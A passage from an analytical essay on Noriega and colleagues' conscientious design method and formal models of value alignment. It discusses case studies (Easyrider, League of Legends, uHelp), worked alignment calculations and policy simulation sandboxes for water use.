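Noriega and colleagues give different stakeholders priority at different times. The owner starts the design and decides whether to launch, so the owner's values come first at that point. During evaluation and updating, the users' values take precedence. The engineer then prepares a new version, and the owner, who "has the last word", decides whether to release it.

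If the stakeholders cannot agree, the paper recommends adding observable features that matter to the dissatisfied party, along with the means to achieve them. Easyrider could introduce a waiting list and record how many returned seats it resells. The stakeholders can also change the weight of each value or relax their thresholds. A waiting list might fill the seven seats, whereas lowering the minimum from 60 to 55 per cent leaves the train as it was and only reclassifies a failure as a success. The paper sets no limit on how far the parties may relax their standards.

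The authors point out that users have some bargaining power because the system's success depends on them. How much they have depends on whether they have an alternative. A tourist can take the bus, but a commuter with one railway line and one ticket service has little bargaining power.

People who do not use the service are in an even weaker position. The heuristics guarantee a say only to direct stakeholders. Easyrider's indirect stakeholders, who include residents of the cities the trains serve, must rely on someone in the process to raise their concerns, for example under the heading of responsibility.

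### League of Legends and the definition of good conduct

The multiplayer game *League of Legends* shows what can happen when a system's owner interprets a value alone. Players form temporary teams, often with strangers, and abusive behaviour between teammates spoils the fun. Noriega and colleagues recount in the 2021 article that the company tried several remedies.

At first the company punished offenders, with selected players acting as a jury that judged complaints. It later replaced the jury with an automated system, which critics found not transparent enough. It then introduced rewards. Teammates could give one another positive feedback, which appeared as a numbered badge and could bring extra rewards in the game. The company has changed the details over time, but it is still criticised for deciding what counts as a breach of the "honour rules" and for giving players no part in deciding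 how to assess whether the game is fun.

In terms of the heuristics, the problem is how the company interprets the value. It could improve its detection of offensive language and still punish banter that a group of friends enjoys, or miss the quiet sabotage that other players resent most. A high honour score would then be much better evidence that a player conforms to the company's idea of good conduct than that anyone enjoyed playing with them.

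Conscientious design would require the company to consult its players before settling on an interpretation. But the owner has the last word, so the company could listen to them, keep its own definition and still follow the procedure. The method makes such a decision easier to see and criticise, because somebody has to write down the interpretation and the threshold.

### uHelp and the evidence from use

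None of these cases tests the method. The authors call Easyrider a "toy example", and *League of Legends* is an existing game that they analyse in hindsight. Of the systems they present as conscientious design, people have tried only uHelp, a smartphone app developed at the IIIA for communities whose members help one another.

In the manifesto, Noriega and colleagues imagine a group of single-parent families who share babysitting, school pick-ups and shopping, and lend each other things such as strollers. They list the values that the app should respect:

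- solidarity, so that people help for free;
- reciprocity, so that nobody only takes;
- involvement, since older people may want to help too;
- safety, so that only people with proper credentials can pick up a child;
- privacy, both of personal data and of members' behaviour;
- trust, which members require more of for some tasks than for others and which changes with experience.

These values can conflict. A parent with a long illness may need help for months without being able to return it, which is acceptable under solidarity but not under reciprocity. The plan was for the community to settle such questions itself. Members would decide on their norms in ordinary language, software would translate the norms into a formal specification and modify the app to match, and the app would enforce them. This would give users far more power than the players of *League of Legends* have. In 2016, however,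 important parts of the plan had yet to be developed, including an environment in which members could argue about changes to the norms and a simulator for testing those changes in advance.

The manifesto reports that a working prototype had already been field-tested with real users, and cites a 2012 conference paper by Andrew Koster and colleagues. Those tests came years before the authors set out conscientious design and a decade before the eleven heuristics. They may have influenced the method but could not have tested it in its later form.

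In *uHelp* (2023), a later account of the app, Nardine Osman and colleagues describe it as a platform for building a community of helpful people and helping its members find suitable volunteers. They report that a community of single parents tested the initial prototype.

The manifesto reports no results from the field tests, such as how many requests for help found a volunteer, whether some families did most of the helping, or whether members trusted the people the app suggested. Under the 2022 heuristics, each value would need an observable feature and a threshold. For reciprocity, these could be the ratio of help given to help received and a limit the members had agreed on. The test with single parents shows that the developers could get the app to its intended users, but not that the app promoted the listed values.

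The research council CSIC later offered the software for licensing or joint development in a leaflet, *uHelp* (2024), and described the technology as already integrated in an application. It suggested that other groups, such as chronic patients and the elderly, might also benefit. CSIC also credited the app with promoting volunteering and inclusion, but the leaflet gave no results to support this.

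### Uptake by others

Few researchers have taken up the method so far. Scopus lists ten citations of the 2022 paper by Noriega and colleagues and nine of their 2021 article, which they wrote for practitioners. The University of Bath's research portal records 187 downloads of the 2022 paper. Citations and downloads are poor measures of practical use, since a company could apply the heuristics without publishing about it. But neither paper describes a system that an outside team designed with the method.

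Noriega and his co-authors were also slow to extend conscientious design to services that people already use. In 2016 they did not want to fight "Facebook windmills", and suggested small add-on programs that would warn users when a service conflicted with their values. Six years later, they still listed adding such functions to existing systems as future work, along with a collection of worked cases to help others get started.

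## Measuring alignment: Noriega's account and his colleagues' formal model

Under the 2022 heuristics, stakeholders rate how well a system satisfies their values. In their 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues argue that such ratings can be objective because of how online institutions keep records.

### From values to measurable states

The argument has five steps.

1. Values determine preferences between states of the world. People who value saving water prefer a town that uses less of it, other things being equal.
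2. The state of an online institution is a finite set of observable facts.
3. For any value, one can therefore rank the institution's possible states from worse to better.
4. Stakeholders can choose states that rank high and adopt them as goals, which the value motivates and legitimises.
5. The institution's alignment with the value is then a function of its state, because the state shows how far it has met the goals.

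The authors call the last step the "objective stance". They treat it as an assumption and offer the other steps as its rationale.

The third step also requires that the institution record the facts on which the values depend. Values rank states of the world, but the institution can rank only what it records. If two situations differ only in something unrecorded, such as whether hotel guests feel watched, no function of the recorded state can distinguish them. The authors' first heuristic partly addresses this by letting the chosen values determine which facts the institution has to represent, but the quality of the measurement is still limited by that choice of facts.

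Noriega and his co-authors also weaken Russell's demand for systems that are "provably aligned" with human values. They take "provably" to mean "informal but objective", so they ask for an observable way to determine alignment rather than a mathematical proof. This makes the problem easier but gives up some assurance, because a measurement covers only what a system has done or what somebody has simulated, while a proof would cover everything it could do.

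For some values, something closer to proof is still possible. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza note that a value can also take the form of a critical state, which the system must reach or avoid no matter what. The system then either satisfies the value or doesn't. A booking site can treat double-booking a room as such a state, and its engineers may be able to prove that the software never does it.

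### Goals, aspiration levels and weights

Most values cannot be assessed with just a yes or no. The 2023 heuristics recommend breaking an abstract value down into a tree of goals until the lowest goals are observable. For example, "environmental sustainability" might lead to saving water, and then to reducing household use, measured as the average cubic metres a household uses per year.

Each goal then gets a satisfaction function, which scores every state by how well it meets the goal, and an aspiration level, which is the lowest satisfactory score. A second function combines the goals into a score for the value.

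Noriega, Poch and Donaire (2025), in *Sandboxing Sustainable Tourism*, give one possible formula for combining several values. Manel Poch and José Antonio Donaire work at the University of Girona's institutes for the environment and for tourism. For a policy Π with n values,

σₑ(Π) = ω₁G(s₁, t₁) + ω₂G(s₂, t₂) + … + ωₙG(sₙ, tₙ)

Here sᵢ is the actual score for a value, tᵢ is its target or aspiration level, and G expresses how much the gap between them matters. The weights ωᵢ represent the relative importance of the values and add up to 1. Because the weighted terms are summed, a policy can fall short on minor values and still count as aligned if it does well on the major ones.

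Designers could find far too many norms, affordances and pieces of information that might promote these goals. The last heuristic is therefore to start with the actions that most affect the most important goals.

### Three judgements and a hotel shower

The stakeholders must agree on the system's goals and functions, but each also keeps their own. Noriega and colleagues therefore propose three judgements.

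- Effectiveness is the degree to which the system meets the agreed goals.
- Adequacy weighs the costs and benefits of the means, including side effects. It helps in choosing between measures that are about equally effective.
- Acceptability combines the stakeholders' individual verdicts on effectiveness and adequacy, which each of them reaches by their own values.

Noriega, Poch and Donaire illustrate the difference with water-saving devices in three-star hotels. They give no figures, so all the numbers below are invented.

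A seaside town requires the owners of 1,000 hotel rooms to install water-saving showers, which cost €400 per room. Let G be the size of the gap between the result and the target, divided by the target, with a positive sign when the result is better than the target.

| Agreed goal | Before | Target | After | G | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water per occupied room per night | 300 litres | At most 250 litres | 220 litres | 0.12 | 0.6 |
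| Satisfied guests | 82% | At least 80% | 84% | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Effectiveness is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.092. This is above zero, so the policy succeeds on the agreed values.

It also does well on adequacy. If guests occupy each room for 250 nights a year, the showers save 20 cubic metres per room, or 20,000 in total, for a one-off cost of €400,000. They would be a better means than a plant for recycling waste water that saved the same amount for €900,000.

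With water at €2.50 per cubic metre, a shower saves the owners €50 a year and takes eight years to pay for itself, but they expect an investment to do so in four. Their score for payback is (4 − 8)/4 = −1. If they give payback a weight of 0.8 and water 0.2, their overall score is −0.8 + 0.024 = −0.776, and they reject the policy.

A subsidy of €200 per room would shorten the payback period to four years and raise the owners' score to 0.024, just enough for them to accept. Effectiveness would stay the same, but taxpayers would bear half the cost, and residents might object in turn.

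The method does not specify how to combine these verdicts. Averaging over everyone concerned would let thousands of contented tourists outweigh a few dozen owners, whereas using the lowest score would give the owners a veto.

### The formal model of Sierra and colleagues

Noriega had already helped develop a more mathematical account, which Sierra and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2019. In the published version, *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues calculate how well a norm aligns with a value.

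They describe the world as a set of states connected by actions. A function Prf expresses, as a number between −1 and 1, how much a person or software agent α prefers a state s′ to a state s with respect to a value v. A norm changes which states actions lead to. With a 20 per cent income tax, for example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has 80 per cent of it.

The alignment of a norm n with the value v is the average preference over all steps of all possible paths in the world where the norm applies:

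Algn(n, v, α) = [Σₚ Σ_d Prf(s_d, s′_d)] / [Σₚ length(p)]

Here p runs over the paths and d over the steps of each path, and s_d and s′_d are the states before and after step d. A positive result means the norm is aligned with the value for this agent, and a negative result means it is misaligned. Since there are usually too many paths to check them all, the authors suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length.

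They try this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The value is equality, and the three norms are no tax, a fixed tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

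On the strictest reading of equality, inequality is the difference between the players' total gains divided by the larger total, and Prf is how much a step reduces it. Suppose both players start with nothing and cooperate once, and then the second player defects.

| Norm | Totals after round 1 | Totals after round 2 | Final inequality | Alignment over this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 and 6 | 6 and 15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
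| Fixed tax | 4 and 4 | 4 and 10 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Incremental tax | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 0.57 | −0.29 |

The fixed tax changes nothing because it shrinks both totals by the same factor. The incremental tax helps slightly. Sierra and colleagues found the same ranking of norms when they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds in which one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, no norm was better than the others.

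The order of the three norms depended on what "equality" meant. For a player who wants equality only if it costs them nothing, the norms usually came out level. In another of the authors' readings, the player cares only about personal gain, "regardless of equality". For a player of this kind who always cooperates, they report that no tax is best and the incremental tax worst. (This order does not follow from their formula if the players start with nothing, because each tax then reduces all of this player's gains by a constant factor, which cancels out.) The model therefore allows any preference to be given any label, and someone has to judge separately whether the label fits.

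### What the formula computes and what people negotiate

The two accounts share the idea that values rank states, but they measure different things.

| | Sierra and colleagues | Noriega and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the score | A norm or set of norms | A whole system with its rules and other means |
| Quantity | Average change per step | Level reached, compared with an aspiration level |
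| Point of view | One agent's, or a group's after aggregation | The agreed one, then each stakeholder's |
| Costs and side effects | Count if they affect someone's preferences | Have a separate judgement, adequacy |

Judging a norm by the change it produces can give the opposite verdict from judging it by the level reached. If a norm leads hotels to cut their water use from 400 to 350 litres per night, it can score well even though the town still misses its target of 250 litres. Conversely, a norm that keeps an excellent situation exactly as it is has an alignment of zero in the formal model.

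The strict equality measure also depends only on the beginning and end of a path. Each step's score is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the intermediate terms cancel. Ten rounds with extreme inequality in the middle score the same as ten rounds without it that start and end at the same levels of inequality. The authors suggest that a refined version could account for such fluctuations.

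Their formula produces a result only after somebody has supplied the preferences and chosen how to combine them, and conscientious design leaves both to negotiation. They leave the method of combination to future work, but point out that the order of combining can change the result. Suppose Ana scores a change at 1 for security and −1 for privacy, while Ben scores it at −1 and 1. If each first averages their own two scores, both get 0, and so does the group. If the group instead takes the lower score for each value and then averages, the result is −1. With simple averaging throughout, the order makes no difference, but people would have to agree to use it.

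The formal model is more useful when there are many candidate norms, since people cannot negotiate over thousands of combinations. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra develop a method for generating value-aligned sets of norms automatically. A sensible approach would be for stakeholders to settle the preferences and software to search for norms that satisfy them.

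### Noriega and Plaza's research programme

Noriega and Plaza treat the measurement of alignment as part of a wider study of autonomy, governance and values. They say designers can build a value into the rules that govern everyone's interactions or into the decision-making of an individual artificial agent. For example, a town can limit how much water hotels use on their gardens, or a hotel can install irrigation software that weighs water use against the look of the lawn. Such software may respond in a fixed way, learn from experience or reason explicitly about values.

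At the end of *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza call for an "AI-inspired" theory of values that would extend existing theories to artificial agents and to groups in which those agents act with people. They want to study values as early AI researchers studied cognition, by drawing on several disciplines and working on a few model problems. The value alignment problem would guide the work, and the paper's four settings would supply the model problems.

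Policy simulation is the most developed candidate for such a problem. Perello-Moragues and Noriega had earlier proposed it as a landmark for value alignment, by analogy with chess in AI. The analogy is weak in one respect, because everyone recognises checkmate as success, while the people who build a policy simulation also have to choose the criteria for a policy's success.

### Policy sandboxes

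A policy sandbox is a simulation in which people can try out a proposed public policy on modelled individuals and judge it by explicit values. Noriega, Poch and Donaire describe three components. A physical model covers things like water supply and the effects of actions. An institutional model contains laws, procedures and incentives. The third component models about fifteen types of individual agent, including tourists, hotel owners and residents. An agent takes an action relevant to the policy only if it has the ability, motivation and opportunity.

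The users choose a scenario, introduce a policy, run the simulation several times and assess the results with the three judgements. If they are dissatisfied, they first adjust the details of the measures, then the targets, then the indicators, and may eventually change the assessment functions. The sandbox is meant to reveal unexpected effects and help the parties agree. As with Easyrider, users who fail to find a better policy can end up setting an easier target.

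The tourism sandbox is only a design, but Noriega has helped build working simulations of water policy. In *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents*, Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues (2021) modelled households in metropolitan Barcelona. The households pay for water, influence one another and may adopt water-saving technology or habits, depending on their motivations. The researchers combined three scenarios of demographic and cultural change with two measures, water tariffs and water-saving requirements for new households. In all three scenarios, total water use grew while use per person fell, in agreement with conventional models. The measures' effects varied with population growth, cultural trends and social influence.

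Vidal-Lamolla, Molinos-Senante and colleagues (2024) compared more policies in a later simulation study, *Assessing urban water demand-side management policies before their implementation*. They gave each household one of four socio-cognitive profiles, varied household incomes, and ran 125 scenarios that combined nudges with tariffs that charge more per unit as consumption rises. Richer households cut back less. Nudges and other non-price measures reduced water use more than pricing did, which the researchers attribute to the priority of environmental concerns in saving water. The modellers assigned the profiles, so the result depends partly on how well these match real people.

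Noriega's papers differ on how far such results can be relied on. The tourism paper requires a sandbox to make realistic predictions, but the Barcelona paper calls actual prediction of social systems "practically impossible" and uses simulation to clarify how a system behaves under different conditions. The second view is safer for anyone deciding on a real tariff. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues also warn that, in the worst case, policy simulations may lead decision-makers to abdicate their responsibility.

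### Can the stakeholders agree?

The 2023 account assumes that stakeholders can reach consensus on values, goals, ways of combining them, and criteria for alignment. This is a strong assumption, and Noriega and Plaza acknowledge that a project may end if stakeholders cannot agree on the initial list of values. Who takes part also matters, and Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks who has the right to decide which principles AI should follow, and on what basis.

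The best reply is that people can agree on a goal without sharing the value behind it. Noriega, Poch and Donaire look for agreement on concrete indicators to avoid a debate about values. One resident may want lower water use to protect a river and another to reduce bills, and both can accept a target of 250 litres. Acceptability still reflects any remaining disagreement.

This works when different values favor the same outcome, but not when one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the hotel owners before the subsidy, unless someone can compensate the losers. A simulated tourist's approval follows only from what the designers assumed about tourists, so it is not consent. Noriega and Plaza let real people take part in simulation runs, which would reduce this problem.

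### What indicators miss

Like Easyrider's thresholds, the hotel target is a proxy. An owner could meet it by sending the laundry to an outside firm, which would reduce the hotel's water use per room without reducing the town's total use.

Designers can respond by adding indicators. Noriega, Poch and Donaire distinguish an indicator, such as water use per room, from an index that combines several, such as the total reduction in the destination. Designers could use the index to detect the laundry trick if the firm was in town. Critical states can protect whatever the stakeholders refuse to trade away, and regular revision lets them correct mistakes.

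Joe Edelman and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to rankings themselves. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they argue that preference orderings and utility functions are poor at distinguishing lasting values from passing preferences. They call for "thick" models of value, with enough structure for a system to reason about values and apply them in new situations. If the town built a desalination plant that made water plentiful but used a lot of energy, a ranking by litres would still favour short showers, although the reason for them might have disappeared.

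Noriega and his co-authors could reply that the goal tree links each indicator to the value it serves, and that stakeholders who remember why an indicator was chosen can change it. That is a good answer for a town council that reviews its policy every year, but a weaker one for an artificial agent that meets a new situation between reviews and has only the ranking to guide it.

### Do only results count?

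Noriega and colleagues concede that some of their heuristics together amount to "a weak form of consequentialism", the view that the worth of an action depends on its results. They call it weak because they identify values with goals only within one institution and only by the stakeholders' agreement. Sierra and colleagues adopt consequentialism openly and accept that it eventually commits them to measuring different values on a common scale. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes a consequentialist stance and represents an agent's value system as a weighted sum.

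People often care about how a result comes about, which the formal model can miss. Suppose one hotel reaches 220 litres by asking guests to take shorter showers, and another by secretly cutting off the hot water after four minutes. In the model, Prf compares the states before and after an action, not the action itself, so the two hotels get the same score if their recorded states are the same.

A defender can add the missing fact to the state by recording whether guests knew about the limit. The two cases then differ, and a value such as honesty can rank them. But in a weighted sum, enough saved water could still outweigh the deception. To rule that out, the stakeholders would have to make undisclosed limits a critical state that the system must always avoid, which works much like an ordinary moral prohibition. They can do this only for wrongs they foresee and that show up in the record.
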